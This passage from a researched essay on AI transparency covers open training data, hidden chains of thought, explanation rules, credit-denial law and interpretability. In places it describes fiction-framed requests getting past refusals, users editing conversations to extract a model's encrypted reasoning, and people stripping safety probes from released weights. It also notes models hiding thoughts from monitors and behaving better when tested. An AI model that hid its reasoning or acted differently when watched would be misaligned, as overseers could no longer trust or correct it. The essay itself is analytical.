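The other remedy is to publish more about ordinary models. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that the black-box label suits the industry because mystery helps to sell the product and hides how much companies could disclose today. Companies could publish the choices people made about system prompts, training data, the criteria for judging that data, and changes to text on its way to or from the model. As Salvaggio puts it, "Interpretability is not transparency". Users understood Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk as soon as they read it, which supports the point.

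Companies that call a model open usually mean that they have released its weights, but researchers also need the training data to find out which examples led to a particular behavior. Ai2, the research institute that makes the Olmo models, publishes their training data along with the weights, the training recipes and copies of the models from intermediate stages of training.

In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used this material. The data included about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, which Ai2 had used to shape Olmo's behaviour. *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that Goodfire's researchers ran such pairs through a model before training and looked at which concepts separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. From this they predicted what the model would learn, and their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what it then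 learned.

Training on these pairs improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to help with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the harmful request was framed as fiction and the preferred answer complied. Before this training, a model refused to help a supposed thriller writer describe an illegal conversion of a pistol to automatic fire, but afterwards it tried to help. When the researchers corrected for the faulty pairs, the model refused again and kept most of its other gains. In an earlier Goodfire experiment on Olmo 2 7B, removing the suspect pairs reduced a similar behaviour by 63%, while swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed.

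The method also revealed behaviors that nobody had thought to test for. The model had become prone to writing stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. It had also learned to offer more web links on sensitive subjects. Almost all of these links were invented, and Goodfire could only partly correct the problem.

Other habits may not come from any small group of examples. Contributors to an AI safety forum tried a similar exercise with a small sample of the data from an earlier stage of Olmo's training. Removing the examples that seemed most responsible for habits such as validating users' feelings usually worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusals were the main exception, which fits Goodfire's success with them.

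Nobody needed Ai2's permission to choose what to examine or publish in these studies. That settles three of the four questions about oversight in outsiders' favour. Nothing obliges Ai2 to act on the results, although anyone who uses Olmo can correct their own copy.

The Olmo work also shows that Salvaggio underrates interpretability. The faulty pairs were public, but reading them all at a minute each would take one person about 540 eight-hour days. Publishing the data made it possible to trace the fault, but Goodfire still needed interpretability tools to do so.

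### What openness costs

Critics reply that readable models may be less accurate. The loss is often close to zero for tables of meaningful data, though Rudin admits that building such a model takes computing time and expertise that many organisations lack. For language models, the loss of accuracy is still uncertain.

Misuse is a more serious objection to releasing weights. The probes that Google and Reflection AI use to catch cyberattacks work because those companies run the models themselves. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the probes and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Open training data could also help that person, because the pairs that weakened Olmo's refusals would weaken another model's. These dangers grow with a model's abilities, so they are a much stronger argument against releasing a frontier model's weights than against publishing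 a three-rule list or a system prompt.

Secrecy can also stop people from gaming a model, and developers have trade secrets to protect. On gaming, Rudin argues that a well-designed model should make it hard to get a better score without real improvement. For example, applicants who raise a sound credit score by paying off debts have become safer borrowers.

The best open-weight models also trail the strongest closed ones by some months, and the fully open models are much smaller. Olmo 2 7B has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so findings from it may not hold for the largest systems. These limits matter little to a lender choosing a credit model, but they matter a great deal to anyone worried about what the most capable models can do, because those models are closed.

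## The case against wide disclosure

Companies that keep their most capable models closed argue that publishing more about those models would help competitors and attackers. Some academics with no commercial stake are also sceptical, because they think disclosure often does the public little good and rules requiring it can backfire.

### Copying and attack

Disclosure can transfer the value of a discovery from the firm that paid for it to its competitors. Developers worry about this most with chains of thought, because a competitor can use them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns to predict each token of the teacher's text, so a worked solution gives it far more to learn from than a bare answer does, and also shows the method.

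Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, shows Claude finding the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. Claude reasons that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, so the answer is 21. A competitor who sees only the answer can train a model on one number, while one who sees the reasoning can train it on a procedure that works for any pair. This procedure is more than 2,000 years old, but competitors can also use disclosed reasoning to copy techniques that a developer has spent heavily to teach its model.

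OpenAI began hiding chains of thought in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company wanted to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if OpenAI did not train the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and the company did not want users to see the unpolished result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

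OpenAI could publish its models' reasoning without training on anyone's reaction to it, so monitoring does not strictly require secrecy. But the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) points to a fear that publication would tempt developers to train embarrassing thoughts away. A model might then learn to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning and act on them anyway. This is the best argument for hiding chains of thought from the public, because hiding them would protect safety as well as sales. It assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the model computes.

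The largest American developers now all hide the raw text of their models' reasoning. OpenAI offers programmers a summary instead. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted version of the reasoning and an optional summary. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, but customers had to ask their account team for the same from Claude 4 models. Anthropic now states that no display setting returns the raw text. Its newest models show no reasoning by default, and customers who ask for some get a summary written by a different model. They still pay for every hidden token but cannot check the bill against the text.

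Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a further restriction from 2026. The company already encrypted Claude's reasoning, but a user could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's latest models therefore reject conversations edited in this way, unless the user agrees to drop the reasoning. The company describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

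Some models do show their reasoning. The Social Science Research Council reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed all users the full chain of thought of its R1 model, and that users liked the feature very much. Programmers who run OpenAI's open-weight models can also see the models' chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

The council replies to the companies that hiding the reasoning is only partly a technical decision, because it also determines who may interpret the system. It also objects that outsiders cannot check whether a summary is faithful to the original. It proposes graduated access, in which businesses that use AI in critical work would see the full reasoning, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators could audit decision records. In June 2025 it called Anthropic's policy the most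 transparent because the company showed the full reasoning. Anthropic later retreated from that policy, which supports the council's view that competition should not settle the matter, since a developer can withdraw voluntary disclosure at any time.

The danger of distillation depends heavily on how many chains of thought are disclosed and to whom. A distiller needs a great many, while an assessor investigating one incident may need only a few hundred. Businesses are the riskiest group on the council's list because distillers pose as customers, so a developer would have to vet them. Regulators and established research groups are much easier to identify. Copying can benefit society by lowering prices, but it does harm if developers invest less in research as a result or if the copies lack safeguards. European courts have already had to weigh trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation.

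Attackers can also learn from disclosure. Google's researchers published the finding that their probe often missed attacks disguised as stories, which gives attackers a good idea of what to try. Other developers can use the same finding to improve their own probes. The usual compromise in computer security is to first tell the people who can fix a weakness, and publish later. This delays publication but doesn't justify hiding the weakness from an assessor.

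### Seeing without understanding

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people can see a system without understanding it, and can understand it without being able to make its owner behave better. People who call for transparency often assume otherwise. The paper describes ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to AI models.

Google's photo app once labelled Black people as gorillas, and even engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the problem was. A company can hide evidence by disclosing too much, for example by answering a request for its records with hundreds of reams of paper. Whatever it discloses describes the system only at that moment, and the company may change the system the next day.

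Readers who understand a disclosure may still be powerless to act on it. Even if the self-employed applicant could read the lender's network, she could not make the lender retrain it. Shaming a company works only if bad publicity can hurt it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for transparency. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and compare disclosures, and they rarely have the time or training.

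This is a convincing argument that publication is not a complete remedy, but exposure sometimes works, as it did when users found the instruction telling Grok to protect Musk from criticism.

Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, and they do not conclude that outsiders should see less. They want people to examine everything around the code too, including the institutions that use it and who has the power to change it. They also warn against treating complete secrecy and total openness as the only choices. WikiLeaks released an entire database of Afghan war records with some redactions, whereas Edward Snowden gave surveillance documents to journalists he trusted and let them decide what the public needed to know. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) similarly concludes that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. A competent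 assessor with legal powers would meet these objections much better than a public archive.

### Results instead of reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged the same way. If careful tests show that a model diagnoses a disease more accurately than the alternatives, patients should benefit from it even if no one can explain it. Grote calls this position reliabilism in *The Allure of Simplicity* and describes it as an argument from consistency, since it holds models to the same standard of evidence as other treatments.

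London adds that explanations can do harm when people trust them more than results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved the theory. London therefore wants regulators to approve each model only for specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and to keep checking it once it is in use. A general preference for simple models would cause more deaths wherever those models were less accurate.

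Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. London points out that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and became dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needed care. The hospital should therefore test the model on the exact decision it will make. That is good advice, but a trial of that decision might have revealed the error through the deaths of patients with asthma. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the error before the trial.

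Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, extends the argument to language models. Kapoor told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Many effective safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers, work without examining the model's internals. Kapoor also warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate something whose insides they don't fully understand.

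Kapoor is right about harms that a filter can recognise in an answer. The comparison with drugs is less reliable for harms that appear only later or only outside tests, and it breaks down in several places:

- A drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, whereas some models behave better when they recognise a test.
- A pill keeps the same formula after approval, but a developer can change a model overnight, as xAI did with Grok.
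- Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses. People use a general-purpose model for tasks that nobody has tested, so London's own rule would forbid much of its current use.
- In a drug trial, researchers follow the patients who did not get the drug. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot measure how often it was wrong about them.

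*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors more accurate when they work with a model. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a strong case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical model that lacks an explanation. That distinction matters for AI agents, which often act before anyone has checked their work.

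Judging a model by its results also requires substantial disclosure. A drug company has to give regulators its trial data, including the failures. Similarly, anyone evaluating a model needs to know which tests the developer ran, on which version, and what went wrong. London's position therefore supports demanding fewer explanations from developers, but it doesn't justify withholding test results.

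### How an explanation rule could harm customers

Economists have worried that explanation rules could hurt the very customers they are supposed to protect. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, set out this argument in a model of two competing firms, such as lenders that use AI to assess applications. A customer's benefit from buying from one of them is

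u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

Here V is the basic value of the product, q is its quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that does not suit them. It depends on the distance between the kind of explanation the customer wants, x, and the kind the firm offers, e; on how much a poor fit matters, t; and on the level of explanation, ξ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

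In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, two firms each decide whether to offer explanations, then choose their quality q, at a cost of βq², and finally set their price. They assume that explanations cost nothing to produce and do not reduce accuracy, and that every customer buys from one of the firms. They left out copying and attacks because they knew of no evidence that explanations had led to either.

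If the two lenders explain their decisions in very different ways, customers who prefer one lender's explanations will pay a little more to stay with it, which gives both lenders some protection from competition. A rule that forces both to explain more reduces that protection, because fuller explanations suit everybody. When the rule requires full explanation (ξ = 1), the protection disappears, and lenders of equal quality can compete only on price. They undercut each other until neither can cover its costs, and both leave the market, so customers have no lender.

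Solving the model with β and t both equal to 1, and with the firms' methods at opposite ends of the scale, gives these results:

| Required level of explanation | Price | Average cost of a poor fit | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 | −0.007 |

Customers gain from every increase in the required level of explanation except the last, because the firms' price war lowers prices and the explanations suit customers better. At the last increase, the price war ruins the firms and they give up. With these numbers, the firms lose money only when the rule requires more than about 98.6% of a full explanation.

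Even the collapse at 100% is doubtful. Once the last term is zero, t has no effect on anyone's choice. One firm could then profit by offering high quality at a high price and the other by offering low quality at a low price, as the firms in the model do when customers care mostly about quality. Mohammadi and colleagues rule this out when β × t is greater than 4/9, but it is hard to see why t should still matter. They also find that, in this example, firms with identical methods reach no stable outcome if the rule requires more than 44%. This is doubtful too, because identical explanations cannot affect which firm a customer chooses.

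The paper is less critical of regulation than its title suggests. When customers care mostly about quality, both firms offer explanations willingly and a rule does no harm. Mandatory explanation generally leaves society at least as well off as a policy that lets firms opt out, and only a mandate guarantees that customers of both firms get the same level of explanation. Without any rule, firms with different methods explain slightly less than they could, about 97% in the example, even though explaining costs them nothing. In a simplified version where firms have little freedom over price and quality, an unregulated market can do better than a regulated one.

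A later version of the study, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, judges policies only by their effect on customers and takes accuracy into account. It finds that flexible rules do better than full transparency or no regulation. This is a reasonable warning against requiring full transparency from everyone.

The model's most serious limitation is that it assumes everyone gets the product, so it leaves out refused applicants, who most need an explanation. It also omits the value of an explanation as evidence of discrimination, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether a lending rule is worthwhile.

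### Disclosure in confidence

Confidential disclosure avoids most of these difficulties. If lenders explained their decisions only to a regulator, customers would see the same differences between lenders as before, so the price war would not start. An assessor bound to secrecy could read chains of thought without publishing material that distillers could use, and could report a weak safeguard before attackers learned of it. Leaks remain possible, and developers already cite such risks when they redact outside assessments, but structured access and on-site inspection can reduce the risks. Ananny and Crawford's doubts about power still apply to a regulator that lacks expertise or cannot impose penalties.

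A more awkward objection is that audits may give firms a reason to make their models harder to understand. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm might break the rules. Its expected fine is

(1 − p) × m × η × F

where p is now the chance that the algorithm complies, m is the chance of an audit, η is the chance that an audit detects a violation, and F is the fine. Suppose the algorithm has a 10% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of an audit is 50% and the fine is $10 million. If the algorithm is clear enough for audits to detect 80% of violations, the expected fine is $400,000. If it is so opaque that they detect only 20%, the expected fine falls to $100,000.

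Opacity also harms the firm, because it makes the firm's own faults harder to find and correct. Lambin and Raizonville find that when audits work equally well on clear and opaque algorithms, the threat of an audit always encourages firms to understand their algorithms better. But if audits work much better on clear algorithms, firms may prefer to obscure theirs. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can then make matters worse, because the regulator may concentrate its audits on the clearest ones.

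In such cases Lambin and Raizonville suggest either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. The minimum standard seems more suitable for powerful models, whose failures can harm people who never agreed to use them. For example, a regulator could require developers to keep chains of thought and monitoring records for a fixed period, and treat missing records as a separate violation. A developer would then save nothing by destroying evidence if the penalty for missing records was at least as large as the fine it hoped to avoid.

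## Can people judged by a model rely on the explanation its owner gives?

A regulator that distrusts a lender can demand its records, whereas the self-employed woman whom the lender refused has only a letter. Laws in the United States and the European Union entitle her to reasons, but that right helps her only if she can tell whether the lender has given the true reasons or just convenient ones.

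### What US law promises a refused borrower

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people refused credit a right to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. The lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the rule's text on the forum BankersOnline.

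The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to describe the factors it actually scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

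In April 2025, Amodei called opacity "literally a legal blocker" to using AI models in mortgage assessments, and the CFPB's published guidance at the time gave his claim some support. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), it said a lender may not use a black box that prevents it from accurately identifying specific reasons. A year later, the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form was enough only if that reason was specific and was a principal one. The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the later circular created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it.

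Even under this guidance, a lender could use a model that nobody fully understood, provided it could still name the principal reasons accurately. The CFPB then withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The bureau said it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center, in a library entry on the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), counts 67 withdrawn documents and maintains that the notice does not question the content of any of them. That is slightly overstated, since the notice criticises one opinion about fees and complains that many documents went beyond the law. But it does not specifically criticise the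 two circulars on credit decisions.

The regulation underlying the circulars remains in force, so a lender that cannot identify its reasons is still breaking the law in December 2026. Amodei's claim is too strong for models that score a list of factors, because a lender can run a post-hoc method on the model and send the applicant the factors it identifies, though these may not be the accurate reasons. His claim is more convincing for a language model that reads a whole application as text, since such a model has no list of scored factors to choose from.

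A rule in effect since July 21, 2026 changed three other parts of Regulation B (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). It removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, even if nobody intended them. It also changed the provisions on discouraging people from applying and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons, but without the effects test the reasons are less useful. If the applicant learned that frequent moves were a proxy for renting in certain districts, and that this hurt one racial group more than others, she could no longer use Regulation B to challenge the policy for that effect alone. Two organisations sued over the changes in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer,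 2026).

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). An applicant could then catch a wrong address history, though a list of data would not tell her how the model used it. The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported.

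### A ten-euro phone contract and the right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract.

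A mobile operator in Austria refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had made the assessment, she learned little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company appealed, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then disclosed nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough.

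CK went back to court. By then, the Vienna court saw clear signs that what the company had told her was untrue. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, but the operator had received an assessment that she was too great a risk for €10 a month. She could tell something was wrong only because the score contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score and a plausible but false reason for it, she would have had no sign that the reason was false.

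The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also thought CK should get a list of scores the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had told her the truth.

The EU court agreed that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation", covering the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. The complexity of a model does not excuse its owner from explaining it. But the court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that an explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so sending someone a complex formula, or a description of every step, would not satisfy the law. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data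 would have changed the result. If the company had given CK one score and the operator another, it would also have to explain the difference.

The court ruled that a company cannot refuse to answer by claiming a trade secret, and that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. But the person does not automatically get to see the secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much to pass on. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

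The ruling clearly helps people get reasons for a decision, but it helps them less in checking those reasons. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the company's account was accurate. The EU court required the account to describe what actually happened, but did not say that CK herself must be able to test it. In practice, the authority does most of the checking.

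The right is also limited to decisions that machines make alone. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank whose staff seriously reconsider each score may still fall outside the right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final choice. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

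The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it relies on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no effect yet. As of December 2026, data protection law is the safer basis for a claim.

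### Why the explainer can choose the answer

The law in both places assumes that there is a correct explanation for the lender to give. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, dispute this for black-box models. They contrast a bank explaining a refusal with an engineer debugging a model or a company helping doctors to recognise skin cancer. The engineer and the company want the explanation to be as informative as possible. The bank does best with an explanation that nobody can contest, because the applicant may use it against the bank.

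A bank that wants a convenient explanation for its model's decision can usually find one without lying. A complicated model is a mathematical function that different explanation methods summarise differently, so its output has no unique "true reason". The bank can choose the method, its settings, the people it compares the applicant with, and even the model itself, as long as the model is accurate enough. The applicant sees only the result, and an expert who examined all the choices would often have no grounds for calling any of them wrong.

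Bordt and colleagues tested explanation methods on small public datasets. In one experiment, a model used 12 facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 87% of the time. The researchers applied four explanation methods to the same prediction. SHAP compares a person with a reference group and divides the difference in the result among the inputs. In its explanation, age contributed strongly. DiCE looks for changes that would reverse the result, and it put most weight on income from investments.

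The researchers also used the same explanation method, SHAP, on different models. Two diabetes models agreed on 94% of patients, but SHAP could give different reasons even when the models agreed about a patient. On a breast cancer dataset, the researchers trained one model properly and another on random diagnoses. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. The last result is the most troubling because a patient could have received a convincing explanation from a model that had learned nothing useful.

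Counterfactual explanations, which the EU court seemed to favour, gave the explainer even more choice. In a German credit-risk dataset, each person had more than 100 of them, and a bank could truthfully give a refused applicant any one. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. An applicant might therefore follow the bank's advice and still be refused if the bank had since replaced its model.

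The researchers showed that a bank could pick a convenient explanation, but they did not study how real banks choose their explanations, and their datasets are much simpler than a modern lender's. Other research has shown that firms can go further and design models whose explanations conceal what the models do.

A defender of post-hoc explanations could also reply that the four methods did not contradict each other. SHAP measures how a person differs from a group, and DiCE identifies what would have to change, so their answers naturally differ. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that it is their point, because the explainer decides which question to answer. But the law could remove much of this freedom by specifying the question.

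The argument against relying on post-hoc explanations applies less where both sides want the same thing. The medical case for them, which rests on doctors working more accurately with a model, may still hold. Repeated dealings may also help, since a person who catches an explainer in a falsehood will stop trusting it. But most people apply for a mortgage only a few times in their lives and never see the letters that other applicants received.

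### One refusal, two main reasons

Black boxes are not the only models with this problem. Suppose the lender replaces its neural network with a score that anyone could calculate. An applicant can earn up to 30 points for each of three factors:

- Time at current address earns one point per month, up to 30.
- Debt starts at 30 points and loses one for every $1,000 owed.
- Payment record starts at 30 points and loses five for every late payment.

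The lender approves anyone with at least 60 points. The self-employed applicant has lived at her address for 10 months, owes $15,000 and has made one late payment. She scores 10 + 15 + 25 = 50, so the lender refuses her.

To choose the main reason, the lender can follow the CFPB commentary and find the factor on which she scored furthest below average. This can be the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. At this lender, people who only just pass have usually moved recently but owe very little.

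| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 10 | 16 | 6 | 24 | **14** |
| Debt | 15 | 27 | **12** | 20 | 5 |
| Payment record | 25 | 18 | None | 22 | None |
| Total | 50 | 61 | | 66 | |

A rejected loan applicant's main problem is debt if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but her time at her address if it compares her with everyone. Both methods are officially approved, so the lender can send her whichever answer it prefers. If it worries that someone will ask why it penalises people who move often, it can cite debt.

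When a score simply adds up points, SHAP takes the points a person gets for each factor and subtracts the average for a reference group, which its user chooses. Bordt and colleagues use an invented dataset of two groups to show that this choice can change the explanation. One factor explained a person's result when they compared her only with her own group, but almost all the weight moved to the other factor when they compared her with everybody.

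The lender could solve the problem here by giving both reasons, since the commentary allows for as many as four. That would not work as well for a model with hundreds of inputs, where two methods might each list four reasons and have none in common.

Which reason the letter gives affects what the applicant does next. If she reads "debt", she may use her savings to repay $10,000. If she reads "length of residence", she may stay where she is for another 10 months. Either would bring her to 60 points, which would be enough if nothing else changed. But the letter doesn't have to tell her how much to repay or how long to stay. She might repay $6,000, reach 56 points and be refused again.

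How much she can check depends on her access to the model.

| Her access | What she can establish | What she still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring rules | Her correct total, and every change that would have got her the loan | Whether the lender calculated the averages correctly, and how the score treats other groups |
| Permission to submit altered applications | Whether any change she thinks of would reverse the decision | The effect of facts she does not think of changing, and whether the lender is testing the same model that refused her |
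| Only the letter | Whether the facts it gives about her are right | Whether the reasons are the ones that mattered |

With the scoring rules, she would hardly need an explanation. She would see that either less debt or a longer time at the address would have been enough to get her the loan, so it made little sense to ask for the "main" reason she was refused.

If she were allowed to submit altered applications, she could learn nearly as much. An application with $5,000 of debt would be approved, and so would one with 20 months at the address. One with a clean payment record would still be rejected, with 55 points. If the lender had blamed the late payment in its letter, that result would show that the late payment alone had not caused the rejection. And if the lender went back to its neural network, she could change only the district and see whether the decision changed, a test that a lender's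 letter is unlikely to suggest.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that once an examiner can query a model, explanations of it become useless, because the examiner can test the decisions directly. This is sound for a professional with time and a dataset. But an ordinary applicant facing a model with 300 inputs would not know what to test first, so even a biased explanation could help by giving her a claim to check.

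### Which duties still help

A fixed method would stop lenders from choosing a reason after seeing the case. The CFPB could require each lender to pick one of the two averages in advance, record the choice and use it for every applicant. This would cost very little. Applicants could then compare letters, and a regulator could recalculate the reasons in a sample of them. However, the rule would not make the named reason the "true" one. Lenders would also still choose the model, so a lender that expected awkward questions could look for an equally accurate one that produced more comfortable reasons under the required method.

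**A right to test altered inputs** is less vulnerable to Bordt and colleagues' argument, because its results do not depend on an explanation method. If an application with $5,000 of debt succeeds, that is a fact about the model. The EU court's suggestion comes close to this right, but it lets the company decide which variations to report, whereas a right to test would let the applicant choose which ones to examine.

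Lenders would have reasonable objections. A competitor who knew that the three-factor score was a simple sum could recover all of it with 67 tests, if the lender returned the points each time. Returning only "approved" or "refused" and allowing each refused applicant perhaps 20 tests would make copying much slower. Applicants might also use the tests to learn which false statements would get them a loan, although lenders can verify debts and addresses. The lender would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision, and someone would have to check that the tests used it. If the model were a language model, the lender would also have to repeat each test several times, because such models may give different answers to the same application.

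**Review by an authority that can inspect the model** is the only one of these duties that can reliably expose a pattern across many people. The applicant's own tests might show that her district matters, but not how many others it affects or who they are. An authority can run thousands of applications through the model, compare groups, and check the lender's letters against the lender's records. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* removes the main legal excuse in Europe for keeping the model from such an authority.

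Examiners who already supervise US banks could do this work. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The same article reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that state regulators have explained how their examiners may assess AI. But Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, so an examiner who finds an unintended pattern has less federal law to use in making a lender correct it.

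Bordt and colleagues doubt that authorities will have enough staff to examine these models. Even with the code and training data, an examiner may struggle to reconstruct what a large team built, and the team can defend most of its choices. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the owner this much discretion should forbid black-box models for the use in question.

Review is also slow. When the EU court ruled in February 2025, more than five years had passed since CK won her first judgment, and her case still had to return to Vienna. She could have tried an altered application in a few minutes. An applicant needs the right to run such tests in her own case, and the authority needs to make sure that the lender answers them honestly.

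## How much do today's tools reveal about a frontier model?

An authority that inspects a lender's network or a frontier developer's newest model has to use much the same tools as the owner's engineers, and tools that are good enough for the engineers can still be inadequate for the authority. Engineers can work with a tool that sometimes points to the wrong cause of a fault, because they can make a change, see that the fault is still there and try something else. An outsider deciding whether to trust a model needs to know how often the tool is wrong, especially when the developer or the model would benefit from the mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

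### Are neural networks "already clean"?

The usual explanation for why individual neurons mix several concepts is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation is mostly wrong. He estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

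Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to contain almost nothing but arbitrary mixtures. He retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, they should have remained. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used one neuron for a broad concept, such as all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

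He thinks many of the remaining mixtures are concepts that have grown. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

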